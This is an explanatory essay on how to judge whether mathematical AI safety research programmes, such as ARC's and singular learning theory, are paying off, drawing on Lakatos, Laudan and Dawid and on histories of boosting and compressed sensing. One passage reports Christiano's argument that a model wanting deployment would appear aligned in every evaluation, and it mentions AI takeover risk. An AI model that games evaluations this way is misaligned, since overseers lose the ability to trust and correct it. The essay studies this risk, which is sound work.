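# How to tell when a speculative mathematical research programme starts to pay off for AI safety

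## What is a theory-first safety programme, and what would it mean for one to pay off?

A theory-first safety programme tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe by developing a mathematical theory first and a working safety tool later. The theory may describe how AI systems learn, how an ideal agent would reason, or how people could supervise systems on tasks they cannot check themselves. Several such programmes have full-time staff and proven theorems. According to Resolution, a new non-profit that also takes a theory-first approach, no non-profit of this kind has yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the most capable models.

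Researchers and funders therefore have to decide whether to join, fund or leave a programme before anyone has shown that its theorems, though real, are useful. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how AI systems behave, people have recently made opposite choices. Its founder, Paul Christiano, came back to run it in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. He thinks very few other options compare with that. Part of the attraction is that, if the work fails, he sees a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months.

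David Matolcsi, by contrast, had left ARC after 15 months as a theoretical researcher. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls spending most of that time asking senior colleagues variations of three basic questions. Their answers sounded convincing in the moment, but he could not reproduce them afterwards. He concluded that either the agenda was unsound or he still misunderstood its basics, and he could not tell which. A colleague replied that the doubts concerned finer details, and that nobody could judge them without studying those details. ARC itself recommended Matolcsi's critique to readers who wanted to understand the objections. The two men were judging somewhat different programmes, because the critique predates much of what ARC now considers central, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by an ARC researcher.

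### Networks, training and alignment

Nearly all of these theories are about neural networks, or about agents that people expect to build from them. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest networks have trillions of them. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the network as a chain of simple layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds further weights b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result, which gives σ(Wx + b).

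Nobody sets the weights by hand. Developers train the network instead. They run it on examples, compute a loss (a single number for how wrong its outputs are), and nudge the weights in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is trained to predict the next word or word-fragment of a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, so the loss is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

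A model generalises when it performs well on examples outside its training data, and a low training loss does not ensure this. Levine cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, including random labels. A huge number of functions can therefore fit the same training data. Something in the network's design, or in how gradient descent moves through the possible weights, determines which one the developers get.

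Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training never covered. Levine's example of a failure is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to move right, which earned the same score as reaching the coin in every training level, so the researchers could not have detected the difference from the score alone.

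Six current lines of theory bear on this problem:

- Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs every setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, for models where many settings give the same behaviour.
- Mechanistic estimation, ARC's programme, aims to deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of from sampled runs.
- Debate theory asks when people can trust the outcome of a contest in which AI systems argue against each other, and belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot check directly.
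- Computational mechanics, as *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) applies it, works out what beliefs about the hidden state of a data source a network needs in order to predict the data optimally.
- Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, such as programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate.
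- Work on verified safety guarantees seeks proofs that, under stated assumptions, a system will stay within agreed safety limits.

### From analogy to use

A theory usually needs a lot of work after its first suggestive idea before anyone uses it day to day. That work divides roughly into six stages.

1. An analogy: someone notices that AI systems resemble something that a branch of mathematics or physics already describes. Training has sudden jumps, for instance, and so does freezing water.
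2. A formal model: researchers define the objects precisely enough to prove theorems about them, usually under assumptions that real systems break.
3. A measurable quantity: the theory yields a number that someone can compute for an actual trained network.
4. A tested prediction: researchers derive from the theory what an experiment should find, run it, and could have found otherwise. Often they start with a toy model, a system small or simple enough to analyse fully.
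5. A useful tool: a person with no interest in the theory gets a job done better by using its method.
6. Use in real systems: developers apply the tool to models they deploy, including frontier models (the most capable at a given time), and act on what they learn.

A theory has traction when it produces a tool that does a practical job on real AI systems, not just toy models, and nobody could do that job as well without the theory.

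SLT shows how unevenly a theory can develop. AXRP's podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) reports Murfet, a mathematician, as saying that Sumio Watanabe, with students and collaborators, had developed the theory over 20 years, while Murfet's own group had spent only three or four studying its implications for deep learning. When researchers founded the organisation Timaeus in 2023 to apply SLT to alignment, they had a mature formal model and little beyond it. In its first progress update, Timaeus listed its main uncertainties as whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models. Two decades of theorems had made SLT a serious piece of statistics but had not settled these questions. Researchers have since learned to estimate one of those quantities in trained networks, the local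 learning coefficient, which measures the effective complexity of the solution a network has reached. Whether the theory also predicts which solution gradient descent selects is, in Levine's words, "a central open question". Timaeus's goal for 2025 was nevertheless to develop techniques that could improve the safety of frontier models.

The stages need not come in order. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) observes that steam engines ran before thermodynamics existed. Some theories of deep learning also start from a measured regularity and look for the mathematics behind it. A programme that starts with measurements can still fail to produce a tool, but its researchers at least know that what they are studying exists and can be measured.

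### Three kinds of payoff

Simon and colleagues sort the reasons for wanting a theory of deep learning into scientific, practical and safety-related ones, and a theory's results can be grouped the same way. A theory can add to scientific understanding by explaining why something happens. It can improve engineering, so that developers get a stronger model for the same money, or the same model with less trial and error. It can also lower risk, making harm less likely or less severe because a system behaves differently or because people make a better decision about it.

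The learning rate is an example of the first two without the third. In a conventional set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value that suits a small model is wrong for a large one, and searching for the right value on the large model takes a lot of compute. Greg Yang and colleagues analysed what happens to training as width goes to infinity, and derived a way of scaling the settings that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant. Developers can now tune a small model and use the same value on a large one. This work improved theorists' understanding and saved engineers compute, but the method has no bearing on which goal the large model acquires. It would save as much compute in training an agent that learns "move right" as in training one that learns "reach the coin", and if cheaper training speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems, it could raise the risk.

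Simon and colleagues describe the safety payoff as still to come. They expect a mature theory to identify the variables that regulators and overseers need, and to give the study of what happens inside networks a firmer foundation. Better understanding does not automatically change a model's behaviour or a developer's decision, so someone who funds a programme for the sake of safety has to ask how it would lead to such a change.

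### The case for starting with theory

Supporters of theory start from the limits of testing. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that training data determine a model's behaviour only on the narrow range of inputs they contain. Infinitely many functions agree on that range and differ elsewhere. Testing on held-back data does not help much, because those examples come from the same range. Levine concludes that such a test cannot distinguish two networks that reach the same answers by different internal mechanisms, even if one of them will fail after deployment.

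Rare failures cause a separate difficulty, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates with a calculation. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A tester who feeds the model random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ of them to estimate that probability. An analyst who knew the model's structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with roughly three million samples in all, and multiply the results. Multiplying is valid only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The analyst therefore has to establish the structure from the network itself, and there is no general method for doing that yet.

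Christiano writes that AI systems are already fully aware of being evaluated, and that a system that simply wanted to be widely deployed would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a system, and further training might make it smarter without correcting its goals.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper by researchers working on SLT, makes a different argument. It points out that most current alignment techniques work by shaping the training data. The data shape the structures that form inside the network, and those structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. The paper concludes that developers who want to steer a model's behaviour by changing its data need a deep understanding of how the data shape those structures and how the structures produce behaviour. Without that understanding, they can change the data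 and see what happens, which works as long as mistakes are easy to see and do little harm.

Theory might also give confidence before a system exists. Resolution expects the experimental programmes at AI companies to fall short of this for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because methods developed by reacting to failures give little insight into when they will fail next. One alternative it hopes for is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under assumptions about the training process, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to move practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

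Christiano also argues for beginning now, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He expects that in such a crisis people would gain months or years of extra time, not decades, so much of the thinking about a replacement would have to exist already.

### The case against

The most common complaint is that theorists get too little feedback. An engineer who tries a bad idea on a real model often finds out within days, but a theorist can prove a correct theorem about the wrong object and find out much later, or never. Computers can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe the networks people build, and Resolution itself says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition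 of "mechanistic", one of its central terms, and that nobody has turned one of its oldest hopes, detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, into a well-defined conjecture. During Matolcsi's 15 months, the arguments went in circles, and no experiment was at hand to stop them. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on handing this work to AI, is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods, and treats the remaining conceptual work as harder.

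Defenders answer that theory and experiment can check each other, and that a good theory supplies predictions to test. This argument is convincing only once a programme has produced a quantity that researchers can measure. Before that, a sceptic and a believer can study the same definitions without either changing their mind.

Critics also point out that the systems theorists understand are far from the ones that matter. The systems with exact solutions are much simpler than a modern language model, and Watanabe's central theorem concerns Bayesian learning, while developers use gradient descent. Simon and colleagues accept that building up to large language models will take a long time, but reply that a theory of one small part can be useful long before a theory of the whole, as the learning-rate result was. A partial theory may be less useful for a safety case, because a dangerous behaviour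 could arise from the part it leaves out.

Simon and colleagues note, as encouragement, that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. But Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within the next few years, and calls the challenge of affecting frontier models within two or three years "immense". If both are right, a sound programme could still finish too late, after occupying people who could have done something else. Matolcsi had stayed at ARC partly because he feared that AI safety had no better place for a mathematician who was bad at coding. When he finally applied elsewhere, the European AI Office and UK AISI both made him offers.

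## Which signs of progress should count, and which mislead?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how to judge an unfinished theory. Most of their examples come from physics. Like someone who funds or joins a safety programme, the physicists had to decide how much to stake on a theory that nobody could yet test properly.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that we should judge whole research programmes, because scientists can nearly always rescue a single hypothesis. His 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* describes three parts of a programme: a hard core of claims that its researchers refuse to give up, a protective belt of extra assumptions that they adjust when an observation contradicts a prediction, and a set of methods for solving problems. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and the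 law of gravitation. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, a Newtonian could question the theory of how the atmosphere bends light, or work out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation.

Lakatos therefore rejected Karl Popper's view that scientists should be ready to drop a theory when an agreed experiment contradicts it. Every programme has unexplained observations, and Newton's could not properly account for the motion of the moon when he published it. Lakatos instead judged a programme by whether its adjustments led to successful new predictions. *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970) considers a series of theories, each modifying the one before to deal with some awkward fact. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts a fact that its predecessor made improbable or ruled out. It is empirically progressive if some of those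 predictions also come true. A series that fails either condition is degenerating.

Lakatos's most detailed example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which he discusses in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited with Musgrave. In 1913 Bohr started from a deliberate simplification, a single electron circling a nucleus that never moves. From this he derived the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, including several series that nobody had seen, three of which experimenters found between 1914 and 1924. One known series seemed to contradict the model. Bohr replied that it came from helium, and correctly predicted that it would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine without hydrogen. The experimenter Alfred Fowler pointed out that the predicted wavelengths were slightly off. Bohr recalculated them with a moving nucleus, and Fowler conceded that he was right.

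Bohr answered each objection with a claim that someone could check. About ten years later, his followers were changing m² to m(m + 1) in a formula for the light from molecules only because the new version fitted the data. Lakatos takes this as a sign that the programme had begun to degenerate.

### Working on a theory and relying on it

A researcher can have good reason to work on a theory before anyone has good reason to believe it. *Rationally warranted promise*, a paper on which ideas are worth pursuing, names Larry Laudan as one of the first philosophers to treat whether to pursue a theory as a separate question from whether to believe it. According to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), Laudan's rule is that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it progresses faster than any of its rivals. The rate of progress depends on how effectively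 the tradition's theories solve problems over time. Suppose an old tradition has solved forty problems in a century and a new one has solved five in two years. A student might do well to join the new tradition, even though an engineer should still rely on the old one.

Von Eckardt criticises the rule, and it is hard to apply to a young programme. Five successes in two years may be luck, and the researchers themselves often choose which problems to count. The rule also omits the costs and risks of research and the question of whose costs and benefits they are, all of which *Rationally warranted promise* treats as central. A doctoral student and a funder worried about catastrophe could reasonably make different choices about the same programme.

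Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it is still the most useful one for safety research. Christiano's return to ARC for about a 10% chance of full success makes sense because he was deciding what to pursue. Releasing a dangerous model because a theory implied it was safe would mean accepting the theory, and a 10% chance of being right is too low for that.

### Can a theory gain support without experiments?

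String theory is the best-known test of this question. It is a proposal that everything in physics consists of tiny strings and membranes in a space with extra dimensions, and its supporters hope that it will unite gravity with the other forces. Many of them trusted it for more than three decades without any experimental confirmation. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that such trust can be reasonable, and gives three kinds of argument for it:

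- No alternatives: scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the problem, and have found none.
- Past success: earlier theories in the field that met similar conditions usually went on to pass experimental tests.
- Unexpected explanation: scientists built the theory to solve one problem and then found that it also explains others.

According to Dawid, all three observations support the same hypothesis, that very few theories could fit the data. If so, the theory scientists already have is more likely to be viable, meaning that its predictions would agree with all the data anyone could collect within a given range of experiments.

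Dawid accepts that each argument is weak on its own. Scientists may have found no alternative because they were not clever or diligent enough. A record of successful theories helps to rule that out, but only if the new theory resembles the old ones. An unexpected explanation may come from a hidden link between two problems, in which case it is little evidence for this particular theory. He therefore wants at least two of the arguments together, and all three for string theory. His strongest example is the Higgs mechanism, part of the standard account of how particles get their mass, which physicists trusted almost unanimously before they discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. Even so, he says no scientific theory has ever been established conclusively in this way.

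Critics had already attacked an earlier version of the argument. Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, accuse Dawid of "moving the goalposts". They point out that nobody can know there are no alternatives, and that mathematical conclusions need not apply to the real world. They would ask every theorist what evidence would make them give up their theory. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, adds that every theory lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, also call theirs the only game in town, because they start from different assumptions.

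Rovelli also lists string theorists' false predictions, including black holes at the CERN laboratory and new "supersymmetric" particles at low energies. Each failure should have lowered their confidence, but he reports that the string theorist Joe Polchinski put the probability that the theory is correct at 98.5%. The theory's flexibility is part of the problem. *Data vs theory* quotes the mathematician Peter Woit, who writes that it may have some 10⁵⁰⁰ consistent versions. Physicists could discard every version that conflicts with existing data and still have enough left to match almost any new result.

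Some of this dispute is about the word "confirmation". Dawid uses it for any rise in a theory's probability, however small, while most physicists use it for a theory that experiments have established. Rovelli thinks the looser usage hides the most important difference, which is between theories people trust with their lives, such as Newtonian mechanics, and theories no sensible person would trust that way, such as string theory. Whether people can trust it that way is also crucial for a safety tool.

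Even if Dawid is right, his argument does little to help theory-first safety programmes. He says that support of this kind becomes significant only if experiments have confirmed something else in the same field. Supporters could point to the learning-rate result as a success in a neighbouring field, but they would then have to show that their own programme resembles that work. Their field is also small and young, so a failure to find alternatives may mean only that few people have looked.

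Dawid contrasts physics with medicine. Physicists want knowledge for its own sake, so they value learning that a theory is probably right. Medical researchers may assess an approach only to decide whether to work on it, and in the end they need a cure tested well enough to use. Safety research is much closer to medicine. Dawid's arguments might persuade someone to join a programme, but they could not justify trusting its output.

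### Six tests

No agreed checklist exists for deciding when a mathematical theory has begun to help with AI safety. The six tests below are a working list based on the arguments above and the definition of traction.

1. Measurement: researchers can compute a quantity from the theory on real trained models.
2. Advance prediction: researchers derive a claim from the theory before anyone knows the result, and rival views did not lead people to expect it.
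3. Baseline: a method from the theory does some job better than the best simple method at equal cost.
4. Scale: the result holds on large trained models, after researchers relax the theory's assumptions.
5. Outside use: people with no stake in the theory use the method.
6. Safety decision: the result changes how a developer trains, tests or releases a risky model.

Dawid rejects beauty and elegance as evidence because nobody has a clear way to measure them, and judging a theory's beauty involves no observation of anything outside the theory. The case for measurement is similar, since a quantity that exists only in definitions has the same problems. But a computer will return a number for almost any formula, so researchers can easily produce a measurement without learning anything. They may compute a convenient substitute and keep the theory's name for it, or adjust the settings of the calculation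 until the graph looks right. It helps if they first test the method on small models where they know the exact answer, and then keep the settings fixed.

Advance prediction is a sign of progress that comes straight from Lakatos. Researchers can fake it by making a prediction so vague that almost any result would fit, or by predicting what everyone already expected. In a later essay, Lakatos distinguishes three kinds of suspicious repair to a theory. Some add no new claims, some add new claims that all fail, and the subtlest may add a correct new claim that has no real connection to the programme's own ideas. In AI research, this last kind could occur when an engineer guesses an experiment's result from experience and then credits the theory. Dating the prediction and writing out its derivation makes this harder, as does having rival researchers make forecasts before the experiment.

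The baseline test compares a new method with a simple one, much as Lakatos compared theories. He held that a new theory replaces an old one only if it explains what the old one explained and correctly predicts something more. Rovelli similarly credits the success of Western medicine largely to checking statistically whether remedies work. The easiest way to cheat is to choose a weak baseline. Researchers may spend months tuning their own method and an afternoon on the simple one, or leave out the extra computing their method needs. In a fair comparison, someone who favours the simple method tunes it. Researchers sometimes run such comparisons late, as they did with sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a network, and by then a method may have many users.

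Bohr's moving nucleus is a good example for the scale test. Lakatos accepted Bohr's first version, which described an atom that could not exist, because Bohr planned from the start to remove the simplifications and the more realistic versions predicted more. In AI, a claim can weaken as researchers test it on larger models. An exact formula in a toy model may become a correlation in a medium-sized network, and then a result "consistent with" the theory in a large one. Researchers can also search through many large models, or many parts of one model, and report only where the theory works. They can avoid both problems by stating in advance which models they will examine and how large an error would count as failure.

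Lakatos objected to judging theories by the "number, faith and vocal energy" of their supporters. Use by people with no stake in the theory is better evidence, because they will drop the method when it stops helping. A programme can inflate this evidence by counting downloads, collaborators, former students and people whose grants require them to try the method. Outsiders may also use its software for purposes unrelated to the theory. The evidence is more convincing if people still use the method after their grant ends and can name a task they would do worse without it.

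The safety-decision test is necessary because a theory can pass the other five and have no effect on safety. The learning-rate result comes close to this. Companies have an obvious motive to game the test, and can do so by attaching an impressive measurement to a decision they have already made. Outsiders should therefore ask whether the developer wrote down beforehand which result would delay or change the release. A bad theory can also change decisions, and might persuade a developer to release something dangerous, so a pass means little unless the method has also passed the baseline and scale tests.

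Those two tests matter most in judging whether a programme has traction. Measurement and advance prediction usually come earlier and mostly show that a programme deserves more work. Outside use checks the researchers' claims about their own method.

### How far should one result change an estimate?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Let "sound" mean that the theory describes real networks well enough for a useful tool to follow from it. Then

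odds after the result = odds before × P(result if sound) / P(result if unsound)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A result is strong evidence when it would be much more likely in a sound programme than in an unsound one.

Suppose an observer gives a programme a 5% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 19. Its researchers then use the theory to explain a well-known fact, that training sometimes has sudden jumps. If the theory were sound, they would have a 90% chance of managing this. But clever people can usually find some explanation for a known fact, so they might have a 75% chance even if the theory were wrong. The likelihood ratio is 90/75, or 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 19 and the probability rises to about 6%.

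Now suppose the researchers predict a surprising result in advance, and that they would succeed 60% of the time if the theory were sound and 6% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. It would take 13 independent retrodictions like the one above to have the same effect. In practice, retrodictions would rarely be independent, because the same flexibility in a theory can produce all of them.

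A real prediction can also count against the programme. If this one fails, the likelihood ratio is 40/94 and the observer's estimate drops from 5% to about 2%. Researchers who try and fail to explain a known fact usually publish nothing, so observers don't lower their estimates.

Selective reporting makes a successful prediction much weaker evidence. Suppose the researchers make 20 independent predictions of this kind and announce only successes. They have a 71% chance of at least one success even if the theory is unsound, and are almost certain of one if it is sound. The likelihood ratio of an announced success is therefore about 1.4 instead of 10, and the observer should raise the probability that the theory is sound from 5% to only about 7%.

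These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning shows why the date of a discovery is not decisive. According to Lakatos, Bohr had not even heard of the formula for the known hydrogen lines when he wrote the first version of his paper. He could not have designed the model to fit the formula, so deriving it was impressive even though the fact was old. Lakatos used "prediction" broadly enough to include explanations of known facts, but he still thought it important that followers of Copernicus predicted the phases of Venus, while followers of Tycho Brahe, who kept the Earth at the centre, explained them only afterwards by adjusting their system. Deep learning researchers have published a great many experimental results, and most theories of deep learning have definitions that a researcher can adjust. An outsider can rarely tell whether an explanation of an old result involved such adjustment,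 so it is safer to give such explanations little weight.

### Signs that mislead

Retrodictions are one of several signs that look like progress but have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The number of theorems can also mislead, since a wrong theory can have many correct ones. Dawid doubts the suggestion that physicists should trust a theory more if it leads to a lot of new mathematics. A nineteenth-century mathematician might have found spaces with very many dimensions a rich subject because they went beyond anything physically realistic. Similarly, an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power may be easier to prove things about than a real network. Theorists had also proved correct bounds on how badly a network could generalise, but these were of little use for networks large enough to memorise random labels. Now that AI has made proofs much easier to produce, a long list of them is even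 weaker evidence.

Papers, citations and recruits measure interest in a programme. Dawid observes that a young physicist may work on the most popular theory because it offers the best job prospects. Whether or not its theory is right, a programme with money can hire people, who write papers and cite each other, which attracts more recruits. Citations are more useful when the citing researchers used the method and reported how well it worked, because they then count towards outside use.

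Success in toy models is harder to dismiss, since testing a theory on them can reveal errors in a proof or show that a measurement works. But researchers choose toy models that their theory can handle, and many theories may make the same predictions about a tiny network but different ones about a large one. Failure is more informative than success, because if a theory gives the wrong answer in a model that satisfies all its assumptions, either the theory or the calculation is wrong.

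Shared vocabulary may be the easiest sign to mistake for progress. After Newton's theory of gravitation triumphed, followers of Descartes reworked their metaphysics to describe gravitation in Cartesian terms. Lakatos calls such translation "a mere linguistic exercise", because it produced no new facts. AI researchers borrow words such as "energy", "belief" and "phase transition", sometimes along with the mathematics behind them. One can check whether the mathematics is being used by replacing the borrowed word with a plain description. If "phase transition" becomes "sudden drop in the loss" and every prediction stays the same, the physics has not yet contributed anything.

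### Do early tests kill good long-term ideas?

Lakatos, who helped sharpen the tests, also argued against applying them too soon. He called it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to treat the first version of a programme as something that experiments should refute. It can take decades of theoretical work to reach the first new fact. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, seemed to lag behind a rival for decades, and a strict funder in 1890 might well have stopped supporting it. In 1905 it overtook that rival by explaining why tiny particles jiggle in a liquid.

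Paul Feyerabend, in his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, replied that a standard allowing patience has no force without a time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, and if its supporters are allowed to wait, they can always ask to wait a little longer. Once someone sets a limit, the standard becomes almost as harsh as the one Lakatos wanted to avoid.

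Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused assessing a programme with advising people what to do. He thought people could rationally stick with a losing programme as long as they did not hide its poor record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," he wrote, but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. He also thought that journals should reject papers from degenerating programmes and that foundations should refuse to fund them. But he wanted people to protect new programmes from established rivals for a while.

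The best reply to the objection combines this answer with Laudan's distinction. In the example above, a young programme that has not yet made a prediction stays at about 5%, whereas a failed prediction would bring it down to 2%. If 5% was enough to justify the work last year, and nothing else has changed, it is enough this year too. But the programme's supporters cannot treat another year of theorems as if it had raised the figure to 34%. In the meantime, an observer can reasonably ask them two questions that take very little effort to answer: which quantity they hope to measure and, as Ellis and Silk would ask, what result would make them give up.

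This does not fully protect ideas that develop slowly, because safety research may have a deadline that the kinetic theory never had. Feyerabend saw no principled place to put a time limit, but the arrival of superintelligence may impose one. If it arrives as soon as Resolution says it may, funders may have to turn down some programmes that would have succeeded in thirty years. Funders who expect slower progress in AI can give such programmes longer.

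## How did mathematical ideas in statistics and coding reach practical use?

Four mathematical ideas from statistics and coding have become everyday tools, and their histories are documented well enough to tell what a funder could have seen along the way. Boosting combines many poor prediction rules into a good one. Compressed sensing reconstructs an image from fewer measurements than it seems to need. Low-density parity-check codes protect messages from noise, and differential privacy limits what published statistics reveal about any one person. The time from key theorem to wide use ranged from eight to 43 years.

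### Boosting

In 1988 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a weak learning algorithm can always be used to build a strong one. A strong learner can reach any accuracy its user asks for, given enough examples. A weak learner only has to do slightly better than random guessing, but it has to do so however the examples are distributed. Robert Schapire, whose 1990 paper calls this the "hypothesis boosting problem", proved that a strong learner can always be built from a weak one.

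His proof included a procedure for training three rules and combining them by majority vote. The first rule is trained on ordinary examples, the second on a mixture chosen so that the first is right only half the time, and the third on examples where the first two disagree. If each rule has error ε on its own examples, the combined rule has error of at most 3ε² − 2ε³, so 40% becomes about 35%. Repeating the procedure on the combined rules can reduce the error to any level above zero.

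Few people could use this. According to *Exploiting Diversity for Natural Language Parsing*, the early boosting algorithms needed information that users of popular learning methods didn't usually have, such as how accurate the weak learner was going to be. *Advances in Boosting (Invited Talk)* (2013) credits Yoav Freund with a much more efficient version a year after Schapire's, which still had practical drawbacks. In 1995 the two of them introduced AdaBoost, which solved many of these problems by measuring each rule's accuracy as it went along. It works like this:

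1. Give each of the m training examples the same weight, 1/m.
2. Find a weak rule h that does better than chance on the weighted examples. Its error ε is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give the rule a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that more accurate rules have larger votes.
4. Multiply the weight of each example the rule got wrong by e^α and the weight of each one it got right by e^(−α). Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
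5. Repeat from step 2. To label a new case, add up the votes for each answer and choose the larger total.

Suppose there are ten examples, A to J, each with weight 0.1, and the first rule gets A, B and C wrong. Its error is 0.3 and its vote is 0.42. After step 4, A, B and C each weigh 0.167 and the others each weigh 0.071. The three mistakes carry half the total weight, so the first rule would do no better than a coin toss on these weights, and the learner has to find a different rule.

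| Examples | Weight in round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Weight in round 3 | Rule that gets them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 | First |
| D, E, F | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 | Second |
| G, H, I | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | Third |
| J | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | None |

The second rule has a weighted error of 0.21 and a vote of 0.65, and the third has a weighted error of 0.14 and a vote of 0.92. Each rule alone mislabels three of the ten examples, but together they label all ten correctly. The vote is closest on examples G, H and I, where the first two rules outvote the third by 1.07 to 0.92.

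Freund and Schapire also proved how quickly this works. If every rule has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ, the combined rule gets at most a fraction e^(−2γ²T) of the training examples wrong after T rounds. For example, if each rule's weighted error is at most 40%, γ is 0.1, and 346 rounds are enough to label all of 1,000 training examples correctly. A separate theorem, called a generalisation bound, is needed to limit the combined rule's error on new examples.

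By 1999 the statistician Leo Breiman was calling AdaBoost the best off-the-shelf classifier for a wide variety of datasets, according to *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost* (2012). The committee that awarded Freund and Schapire the 2003 Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science, described the algorithm as widely used in practice. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024) reports that variations of AdaBoost such as gradient boosting are often among the best methods, especially for data in tables. Theory led to AdaBoost but did not fully explain why it performs so well, a question Breiman called "the most important open problem in machine learning".

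A funder in 1989 could have seen that Schapire's proof came with an algorithm and that a specific obstacle kept people from using it. Researchers removed that obstacle six years later.

### Compressed sensing

Each sample a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner takes measures how much of the image consists of stripes of a particular width and direction, and a computer adds the stripes together to form the image. Physical limits on the scanner's magnetic fields restrict how fast it can collect samples, so a patient may have to lie still for a long time. Taking fewer samples would shorten the scan, but many different images would then fit the data.

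The theory grew out of a surprising experiment. In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) tried to recover a standard test image from samples along just 22 lines. The usual method, which treats every missing sample as zero, produced severe distortions. They instead looked for the image that matched the samples and had the smallest total variation, which is roughly the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and this recovered the original exactly.

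They then proved a theorem about when this kind of recovery works. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns a signal of N numbers, most of them zero, sampled at randomly chosen frequencies. The method picks, from all signals that match the samples, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With high probability this is exactly the original, provided that the number of nonzero values is at most a constant times the number of samples divided by log N. A computer can find this signal efficiently, whereas searching directly for the signal with the fewest nonzero values would mean checking an exponential number of combinations.

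The proven constant was far too cautious to be useful, and it badly understated how well the method worked. For a signal of 1,000 numbers, even a fairly weak version of the theorem requires about 400 samples for each nonzero value, so it covers only signals with at most two nonzero values. In simulations by Candes and colleagues, eight samples per nonzero value were enough for exact recovery more than 90% of the time.

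In *Compressed Sensing MRI*, Lustig, Donoho and colleagues explain why the theory suited scanners. Medical images have few important components once a computer converts them into the right form. In one brain image, the largest 10% of the coefficients captured the important information. Scanners already measure frequencies, and their operators can choose which ones to measure. Skipping frequencies at regular intervals produces overlapping copies of the image, and nobody can tell which is real. When operators skip frequencies at random instead, the errors look like noise, and a computer can find the strongest features, calculate the interference they cause, subtract it and repeat.

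In an early demonstration, *Rapid MR Imaging with "Compressed Sensing" and Randomly Under-Sampled 3DFT Trajectories* (2006), Donoho, Pauly and Lustig cut the time for a scan of blood vessels by a factor of five. *From Blackboard to Bedside* (Donoho, 2017) reports that three years later, doctors and engineers at Stanford cut representative children's scans from eight minutes to 70 seconds and kept the images good enough for diagnosis. US regulators approved products from Siemens and GE in 2017, though most hospitals did not yet have the technology. Siemens Healthineers (2017) advertised a heart scan that took 16 seconds instead of four minutes.

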